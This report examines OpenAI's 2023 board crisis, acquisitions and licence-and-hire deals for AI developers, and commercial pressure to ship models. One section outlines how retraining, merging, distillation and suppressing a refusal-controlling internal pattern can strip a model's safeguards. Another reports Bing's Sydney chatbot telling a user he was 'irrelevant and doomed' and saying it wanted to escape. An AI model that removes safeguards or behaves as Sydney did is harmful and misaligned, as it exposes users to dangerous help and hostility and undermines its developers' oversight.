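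The directors were also looking for somebody else to run OpenAI, and that weekend they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. The other directors were more open to it, and he recalled Toner being the most open. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, which suggests a conflict of interest. A simpler explanation is that the board was facing the loss of its staff and approached one of the few organisations that could have replaced them, though Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first.

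Microsoft had no vote on the board and had received little notice of Altman's dismissal. But it had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and a memo to its own board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had accepted a "massive dependency" on OpenAI because Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for its own researchers and OpenAI's. The American Bazaar reports from the same testimony that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues. Microsoft estimated that this could cost nearly $25 billion, or about $32 million per person if it hired OpenAI's whole staff of about 770. The figure was presumably so high because the staff would be giving up valuable shares.

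Other investors, including the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Sequoia, also wanted Altman back. The board reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass. Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both. Instead the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they would resign. Microsoft then said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

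On Monday 20 November, 745 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He regretted his part in the dismissal and said at the trial that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His change of side left three board members who still opposed Altman's return.

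Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was leading a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, with the money going to the sellers, many of them employees, rather than to the company. Someone who owned one ten-thousandth of OpenAI had $8.6 million on paper, and might have had much less if the company collapsed. The dismissal put the sale at risk, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Nobody can say how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty and how many because their colleagues were signing. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

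### Why the threat worked

The board could appoint a chief executive but could not make employees stay. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled the company that held the models' weights, but hardly anyone there would have known how to run or improve the models. A director who thought OpenAI was moving too fast might have accepted that outcome, as Toner seemed willing to do.

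Microsoft's job offer made letting OpenAI collapse much harder to justify. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and, according to GeekWire, Nadella had wanted to ensure it had access to the technology the partnership produced. If it had also hired the staff, it could have continued much of the work. A collapse would therefore have done little to slow AI development, and would have moved that work from the control of a nonprofit to that of a company whose directors answer to shareholders. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. California Insider reports that she also said the offer made the threat of a mass departure more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

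DeepMind's founders had made a similar threat, but Google owned their technology, and they would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere. OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft, which already had the money, the computers and access to much of what they had built.

Even so, nobody had the legal power to remove the remaining directors. Altman's return and their own replacement both required their agreement, which gave them bargaining power. On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott. GeekWire published the names after the messages became a trial exhibit. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to a former Amazon director because of their ties to competitors. That evening Altman proposed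 a board made up of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Smith called Summers too risky. Altman wasn't enthusiastic about the deal either, but he asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Summers joined the board.

| Period | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
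| From the dismissal to the settlement | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

The outgoing directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. OpenAI announced that Microsoft, which had no formal role before the crisis, would get a non-voting observer on the board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions about directors and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board did have that legal right, and Microsoft did not always get its way, since Smith failed to keep Summers out. But Altman was unlikely to propose anyone whom Microsoft firmly opposed. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates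 Foundation who joined the board in March 2024.

### Safety, honesty or bad preparation

In one common reading of the crisis, a board that cared about safety tried to restrain a commercially minded chief executive, and investors defeated it. Altman was associated with faster commercialisation. Less than two weeks before his dismissal, he had presented GPT-4 Turbo and customised versions of ChatGPT at a developer conference, and he was seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for an AI chip company. Sutskever and his allies opposed his hardware plans. The way Altman returned also fits this reading. None of the directors Nadella suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella testified that he did not think safety was the problem. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court she was concerned because the new directors lacked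 the safety experience of those they replaced.

This reading is weakened by the fact that the board was not defending any particular safety measure. It had not ordered anyone to delay a model or change a safeguard, and its announcement did not mention a dangerous product. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

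The former directors largely agree that the dispute was about honesty. Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, rather than from a single event. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. Murati, although she wanted him to stay, testified that he would tell different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court he believes he is honest and trustworthy.

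WilmerHale's review is useful evidence, but the committee that oversaw it consisted of Taylor and Summers, both of whom Altman had proposed as directors in his messages to Microsoft. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI also never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot see which complaints WilmerHale examined or whether it believed them. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons and that they had acted within their discretion. Both findings favour the old board. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but this does not show that the directors were wrong, because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive even when it has no duty to do so.

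The summary also treats honesty and safety as more separate than they are. Part-time directors learn about a model's test results mainly from management, and they cannot decide sensibly about a release if they cannot believe what management tells them. Toner testified that the directors were routinely left uninformed and had learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In 2024 she had also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, said that the board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Zilis had other doubts about Altman's candour, including one that arose from a proposed energy deal with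 Helion, a fusion company in which he and Brockman had financial interests. Both men had disclosed those interests and did not vote. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so her evidence deserves some caution, but her account of ChatGPT's launch matches Toner's.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, explicitly connected honesty to safety. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right, but his answer doesn't establish that Altman did this, and Sutskever's deposition shows how little Sutskever knew about the episode when he wrote his memo.

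That supports a less flattering reading, in which the board prepared the decision badly and the staff were right to resist. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella, who was not a neutral judge, called it "amateur city". The board's strangest decision was to make Murati interim chief executive. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet she wanted him to remain and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. They seem to have assumed that because she had complained about Altman, she would support dismissing him. Field concludes in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that her documents mostly make her own story more confusing.

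The board had a reason to keep its plan secret, because asking more colleagues about Altman would have made him more likely to hear of it. He organised his return so quickly that this fear looks justified. But the need for secrecy before the vote does not explain why the board gave so little detail afterwards. Nadella said he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and staff read in an internal memo that malfeasance was not the reason. Meanwhile, according to McCauley, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

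Employees therefore had good reason to doubt a decision that threatened their company and that nobody had properly explained. They may still have been wrong about Altman, since most had presumably not seen the memo and many stood to lose a lot of money. Murati's evidence is more informative because she shared many of the complaints and still opposed the dismissal, which she thought had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

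The available evidence suggests that the board removed Altman mainly because it no longer trusted him. That distrust mattered for safety even though no particular model was in dispute. The board's poor preparation left it with few supporters. Investors exploited that weakness, though they would have done so less effectively without the staff.

### The difference between deciding and prevailing

A board has formal authority if the law and the company's rules recognise its decisions as valid. OpenAI's directors had this throughout the crisis. For Altman's removal to last, they also needed an acceptable successor, enough employees willing to stay, and a supplier of computing power that would not help him start again. They had none of these, and their formal authority did little to help them get these things.

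The directors could have tried to secure some of this support in advance. They could have hired a law firm to examine Sutskever's evidence before the vote, or suspended Altman during an inquiry instead of dismissing him. They could also have asked Murati whether she would support a dismissal, and explained their reasons to Microsoft an hour or two before the announcement. Each of these steps would have increased the chance that Altman found out early. The steps also might not have been enough, because more care by the board would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI.

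A narrower decision might have lasted. If the board had ordered a two-month delay to a model, few employees would have resigned over it, and Microsoft would have had less reason to prepare a new subsidiary. But the board would have had to rely on Altman to carry out the order and report honestly on the results, and it did not trust him to.

The crisis also complicates the idea that founders need protection from boards to keep AI safe. Altman, the founder whom the board removed, was pressing for faster commercialisation, and another founder had supplied the case against him. A contractual veto or a special class of shares for founders would have strengthened his position rather than that of the safety-minded directors. He needed neither, because his power came from employees who were willing to follow him and another company that was willing to hire them.

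Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. The new directors set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, which could help a future board learn of problems from someone other than the chief executive. They could still legally dismiss Altman, as their predecessors had, but they would know that nearly all the staff had once threatened to leave with him and that the threat had worked.

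## What happens to a model and its team when the developer is bought?

In November 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company. Altman's return made that unnecessary, but four months later Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, without buying it. A larger company that wants a developer's technology can buy its shares, buy its assets, or license the technology and hire the people. The choice determines what happens to the weights, the staff and the developer's safety promises, and whose consent the buyer needs.

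### Three ways to buy a developer

An acquirer that buys the developer's shares gets to elect its board. The developer still owns its weights and employs its staff, and its contracts and debts continue. If some shareholders refuse to sell, the two companies can use a merger instead, which binds the minority once the board and the majority have approved it.

In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses what to take, so it could buy the weights and code without taking on the seller's lawsuits. Under Delaware law, the seller's shareholders must approve a sale of all or nearly all of the company's assets. The seller cannot transfer many of its contracts unless the other party agrees. To keep the staff, the buyer generally has to offer them new jobs.

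In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up continues to exist and keeps its shareholders and its copy of the weights. Employees resign and individually sign new contracts with the buyer. Shareholders usually do not vote on the deal, because the start-up has not sold itself or the ownership of its technology.

| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay in the company, which the acquirer now controls | Pass to the buyer if it buys them | Stay with the start-up; the buyer may use them under licence |
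| Staff | Keep the same employer | Need new jobs with the buyer | Leave if the buyer wants them and they accept |
| Contracts | Continue, unless a clause lets the other party leave | Move, often only with the other party's consent | Stay with the start-up |
| Published safety commitments | Remain, but the new owner can rewrite them | Lapse unless the buyer adopts them | Stay with the start-up, which may have few people left to carry them out |
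| Liability for past harm | Stays in the company the acquirer now owns | Mostly stays with the seller | Mostly stays with the start-up |
| Who must agree | Shareholders, and the board in a merger | The seller's board and usually its shareholders | The start-up's board and each employee who moves |

Safety commitments are fragile in all three kinds of deal. An acquirer that buys the shares could usually rewrite the developer's safety framework on its first day. A promise in a contract with a customer or a government is harder to drop because the other party can sue. Courts sometimes make an exception to the usual liability rules and hold a buyer of assets responsible for the seller's past conduct, if the buyer is really the same business under a new name. Any buyer is responsible for what it does with the model after the sale.

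### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, who had campaigned for DeepMind's independence from Google, founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and much of their team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.

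Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection AI $650 million and hired most of the start-up's 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* cites reports that $620 million was for the licence and $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the licence fee to pay back investors, some of whom got 1.5 times their investment, according to Hu and Varghese in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. These figures come from unnamed sources, and the official account of the deal does not include them.

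That account comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated whether the deal harmed competition. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements behind the announcement. Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of signing, so Inflection could still license the same technology to others. Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it. It also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection temporarily, because Inflection needed their help.

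Inflection's shareholders had more influence than the form of the deal suggests. Microsoft would not make its job offers until Inflection and its shareholders had waived any claims over the hiring. The investors might otherwise have sued, because they were about to own shares in a company without most of its staff. They could protect their investment by seeking payment for the waiver, but it gave nobody a say over the models.

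Microsoft told the CMA that it hadn't bought a business. In its account, employees had individually chosen to resign, and the licence merely let them use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned all its products and could decide what to do with them. The CMA looked at the substance of the deal and found that almost the whole team had moved and could carry on its consumer AI work inside Microsoft, keeping its shared know-how and working habits. AI products quickly become obsolete unless the people who understand them keep developing them, so the technology Inflection retained was worth much less without the team. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired at least part of Inflection's business, but cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

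The same reasoning applies to safety, because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and somebody has to notice and repair the weaknesses. After March 2024 Inflection was legally responsible for Pi, but most of the people who had built its safeguards worked for Microsoft. The team had also left a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public benefit, for a company whose board has no such duty.

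There is no sign that Inflection's founders objected. One witness told the CMA that the deal let the team pursue its ambitions with Microsoft's resources. Another said that Inflection had considered other plans, including selling to businesses, but that Suleyman wanted something else and Inflection then decided the deal was right. The CMA redacted the description of what he wanted. He was evidently a willing participant and perhaps the main one, though it is not public who made the first approach. Hoffman was both a co-founder of Inflection and a director of Microsoft, which had invested in Inflection before the deal.

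Microsoft said it had no interest in a full acquisition because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not need Pi's users or brand. For a while, Pi looked likely to disappear. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes how the new chief executive, Sean White, turned the company towards business customers. Neowin reported that Inflection withdrew Pi from messaging apps. In August 2024 the company limited free use of Pi and backed a tool for exporting chatbot data, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024).

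But Inflection did not retire Pi after its makers left. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) announced better voice and memory for Pi and a related product, Pi Journeys, for people going through changes such as becoming a parent. Pi now runs on what the company calls "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models that it has trained further. The company does not identify the underlying models in the announcement, and the model that ran Pi in 2024 may no longer be in use.

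### Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google hired them back with part of their research team and took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Most employees stayed with the start-up, which kept its product and came to rely more on models published by other developers.

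The founders agreed to this deal. They had once wanted to release a chatbot faster than Google did, so an acquirer that overruled them might have been more cautious than they were.

Licensing Character.AI's technology instead of buying the company also did not keep Google out of a lawsuit. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, arguing that the company's chatbot had contributed to his death. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether Google was liable.

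In 2025 OpenAI was close to buying Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. In July Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to that technology and hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers. Days later Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest of the company, including the product and the brand.

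Windsurf is a clear example of a company being split up. Within a week, its founders worked for Google and most of their former colleagues were about to work for Cognition. The founders had agreed to leave, but the roughly 250 employees who stayed had little say. The public argument afterwards was about whether those employees would get a fair share of the money, not about the safety of Windsurf's models.

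### A hostile bid and two purchases

In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Musk said he wanted to make OpenAI an "open-source, safety-focused force", while Altman suggested that Musk wanted to neutralise a competitor to xAI. Musk may have had both aims. OpenAI's board rejected the offer. When an ordinary company's board rejects a bid, the bidder can appeal to the shareholders, but Musk could not do this because a nonprofit has none.

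The bid still put pressure on the directors. OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up some of its control in return for a stake in the business. A public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to argue that this control was worth much less. Musk's stated aim also shows why a bidder's concern for safety needs scrutiny. If "open-source" meant publishing the weights of OpenAI's best models, the new owner would have released them in a way that nobody could reverse.

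SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, put pressure on a developer that was not for sale. Cursor's founders did not resist the sale. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026 for $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

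Cursor's contract with OpenAI gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, when a new owner gains decisive power over Cursor. OpenAI used that right on 28 August. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI would cut off its models on 12 November and supply no new ones in the meantime, because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The complaint about xAI concerned its use of the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Hart's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026).

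OpenAI cited a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its most capable model. It also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its models' outputs away from a rival that was training models. The threat was limited in any case. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic, though he had reason to play down Cursor's reliance on them.

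OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline, so the cut-off never happened. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that Grok Build will get Astra. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and the protections remain vague. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power. OpenAI may have won real safeguards, or the two companies may have found that they needed each other's business.

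Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face concerns the distribution of models rather than their development. Hugging Face hosts millions of downloadable models, most of them trained by other organisations. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in 2025 its founders turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion. The stake of about 7% would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted to stay independent. In September 2026 they agreed to sell the whole company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of this will go to investors, and employees who join Nvidia can receive up to about $1 billion in shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

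Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open after the sale. In DBTA's *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that developers will be free to choose their models, cloud services and chips, and will not have to use Nvidia's hardware. The Justice Department has begun asking about the sale's effect on competition, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

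A public promise like this is useful because customers and journalists can hold Nvidia to it, but it is much weaker than a contract. Nvidia could keep the site open to everybody and still make its own products easier to use there. The promise also protects access to models rather than safety, so it would give Hugging Face a reason to hesitate before removing a dangerous model.

### How an owner can take a model apart

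An owner with a copy of the weights can dissect a model technically as well as break up its team. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. A language model chooses each word by giving every possible next word a probability. If the teacher gives a word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the student gives it *q*(*w*), a common method adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum, over all words, of

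*p*(*w*) × ln(*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)).

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The sum is about 0.20. If training moves the student to 65%, 22% and 13%, the sum falls below 0.01. An owner can copy the teacher more efficiently than a customer who sees only its text, because the owner can read all the probabilities, while the customer has to learn from one chosen word at a time.

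The student tends to learn what its training examples show. If an acquirer distils a model using programming tasks, the student may learn to program from examples that contain no refusals to help with a weapon. Distillation also doesn't copy the developer's filters, because they are separate programs from the model. But a developer can pass a large model's safeguards on to a cheaper one by deliberately including refusals in the examples. Distillation can also pass on flaws. Researchers have found that a student can pick up a teacher's odd preferences from apparently unrelated data, at least when both began as the same model.

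Merging combines the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging each corresponding pair. The models need the same internal layout, and the result is usually poor unless both descend from the same starting model. Microsoft, for example, could not simply have averaged Inflection's model with an unrelated one of its own. If only one of the models has had safety training, the merged model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than that one did. Merging can also strengthen a model's safeguards if the other model is safer.

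Retraining means training a model's existing weights further on new data. Developers use it to repair flaws and add safeguards, but it is also one of the easiest ways to remove them. Researchers have undone much of a model's refusal training with a small set of harmful examples, and retraining for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. A new owner might damage a model's safeguards by accident while adapting the model to its own products. This is more likely if the people who tested those safeguards have left.

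Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside it. It is the way of taking a model apart that is most likely to improve safety, because it can reveal flaws that ordinary tests miss, and a rich acquirer may be able to do more of it than the founders could. But the findings can also help someone remove safeguards. In several openly published models, researchers found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a request. When they suppressed that pattern, the models complied with harmful requests.

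There is no public case of an acquirer taking apart a frontier model against its developer's safety advice. In the Inflection deal, Microsoft separated a team from its model, but the founders went willingly. OpenAI objected to xAI's use of its outputs, but xAI was OpenAI's rival, not its owner. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an owner can distil or retrain a model on private computers without announcing it, and employees who objected may have signed confidentiality agreements.

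### What founders can write into a contract

A change-of-control clause can let one party leave a contract, or demand new terms, when the other gets a new owner. The clause in OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI three months of bargaining power and, apparently, better terms. A developer could use similar clauses to stop a customer's new owner from getting its latest models. Founders' own contracts could also pay them in full if the company is sold and they resign over safety. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had to stay for years to collect their money.

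A clause triggered by a change in share ownership may not apply to a licence-and-hire deal. Inflection's shareholders, for example, still owned the company after its staff had left. A better clause would also cover the departure of named people or the grant of a broad licence. The right to cancel is of little use if the new owner can easily find another supplier, and cancelling does not undo what the customer has already learned from the model.

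Sellers can also keep a veto over particular decisions, such as publishing the weights or removing a safeguard. The wording has to cover what the buyer might do, and DeepMind's agreement on AGI did not. A veto over one named model would not cover a new model distilled from it unless the contract extended to any system trained on the original's weights or outputs. The sellers would have to discover a breach and persuade a court to stop it quickly, because compensation could not undo the release of the weights. A veto helps only if the sellers are more careful than the buyer, which was doubtful at Character.AI.

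A third possibility is escrow, in which an independent party holds something and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Software customers have long used escrow to make sure they can get a program's source code if its maker goes bankrupt. An escrow agent could hold a copy of a model's weights so that researchers could still study the model if a new owner deleted it. The agent could also keep the weights from the buyer until the model had passed certain safety tests, but this safeguard only works until the buyer has a usable copy. A buyer that had hired the team and had the code and data could also train a similar model without the weights. Every stored copy is also another target for thieves.

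## Does pressure to ship quickly override safety judgements?

A developer can face commercial pressure even if no other company has bought it, because its own executives set launch dates and know how delays hurt the business. This pressure can shorten testing, so that the company releases a model knowing less about it than its staff wanted to. It can also lead executives to release a model against the advice of the people responsible for its safety. Only the second case overrides a safety judgement, and there is much less evidence of it than of shortened testing.

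### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals' launches are the most visible source of pressure to ship quickly. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested that the launch had forced Google to abandon its caution to stay competitive. Business customers can often switch to another developer's model with little work, so a company that launches late may lose them.

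Developers also need revenue from new products. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who testified in *Musk v. Altman*, said that the company shifted its focus from research toward products while she worked there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's lawyer asked her whether AI development needed massive computing power, which Microsoft was supplying. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, OpenAI chose much of this pressure. But if the mission requires building AGI first, the company has to raise money, and investors will want successful launches before they provide more.

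Computing power is AI developers' largest expense, and they reserve it years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026. That averages up to $47 billion a month in new commitments, though the payments are spread over years. The $895.4 billion in Anthropic's accounts is a wider total, so the two figures need not conflict. The paper argues that this capital "bets on speed" and will keep the companies from slowing down.

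Money already spent on a data centre is no reason to hurry a release, because it is gone whether or not the next model ships on time. Bills still to come are a better reason, but the older models go on earning during a delay, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Large fixed bills make that loss harder to absorb, especially if several models are late.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

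A simple game shows how two companies can both rush even though both would be better off if they tested. Each has a new model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to finish testing or ship early. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the companies.

| | Rival tests | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Company 5, rival 5 | Company 1, rival 6 |
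| **Company ships early** | Company 6, rival 1 | Company 3, rival 3 |

If the rival tests, the company gets a payoff of 5 by testing and 6 by shipping early, because it wins customers while the rival is still testing. If the rival ships early, the company gets 1 by testing and 3 by shipping early. Shipping early is better in both cases, so both companies do it and get 3 each, although both would get 5 if they both tested. A company that sees this problem and tests alone gets 1 instead of 3.

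Now suppose that any company that ships early incurs a penalty *p*. If its rival tests, shipping early yields 6 − *p* and testing yields 5, so testing is better when *p* is above 1. If its rival ships early, shipping early yields 3 − *p* and testing yields 1, so testing is better when *p* is above 2. A penalty above 2 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 2.5, for example, shipping early yields 3.5 if the rival tests and 0.5 if it ships early, compared with 5 and 1 for testing.

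A penalty between 1 and 2 can also work, but only if each company expects the other to test. At 1.5, a company whose rival tests gets 5 by testing and 4.5 by shipping early. If its rival ships early, it gets 1 by testing and 1.5 by shipping early. Credible evidence that a rival is testing could therefore keep both companies careful.

The penalty could be a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers, and its effect on the company's decision depends on both its size and how likely the company thinks it is. If a regulator catches one early launch in four, the fine has to be above 8 for the expected penalty to be above 2.

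Repeated launches can partly replace a penalty for shipping early. Suppose each company completes its tests until the other ships early, and then ships early at every later launch. The first company to ship early gains 1 at once, then loses 2 at each later launch. If it values each launch at a fraction *d* of the one before, its later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain when *d* is above one third. This works only if each company can see whether the other has finished its tests. It also fails if a company believes that the next launch will decide the whole race.

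The example leaves out the public, who may suffer most from a bad release. It treats testing as all or nothing, while real companies argue over whether to spend one week or three. It also assumes that shipping early benefits a company, which is not always true. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay soon after its release because it was posting racist and sexist messages. A company with a long lead may be able to finish its tests without losing many customers. Because the game treats each company as a single decision-maker, it cannot show executives overruling their own safety team.

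### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models crossing certain capability thresholds went through a review before their first release or their use in other products. But in 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in a version of Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval.

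The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, and it looked weak at first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released the model without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. It later reversed its denial, according to a letter from two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, to Sam Altman.

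Microsoft ran Bing and presumably decided to start the test. It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders knew, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account. There is also no public sign that anyone warned against this particular test, or that the board examined the model and rejected it. The evidence therefore suggests that Microsoft skipped a required review rather than overruling its result. This is still a serious failure, because a review cannot stop a dangerous model if a partner can start using it first.

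The test may have exposed users to a hostile chatbot. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on "earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020, so Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4. But the replies resembled the new Bing's in February 2023, when the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. If Microsoft had investigated Gupta's complaint, it might have found the problem more than ten weeks before the launch.

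Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. This case is closer to an override, because the developer urged caution and a more powerful partner launched anyway. But the report does not establish that OpenAI asked for a delay, and OpenAI supplied the model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point, but a company can also learn from a small public trial if it reviews users' complaints.

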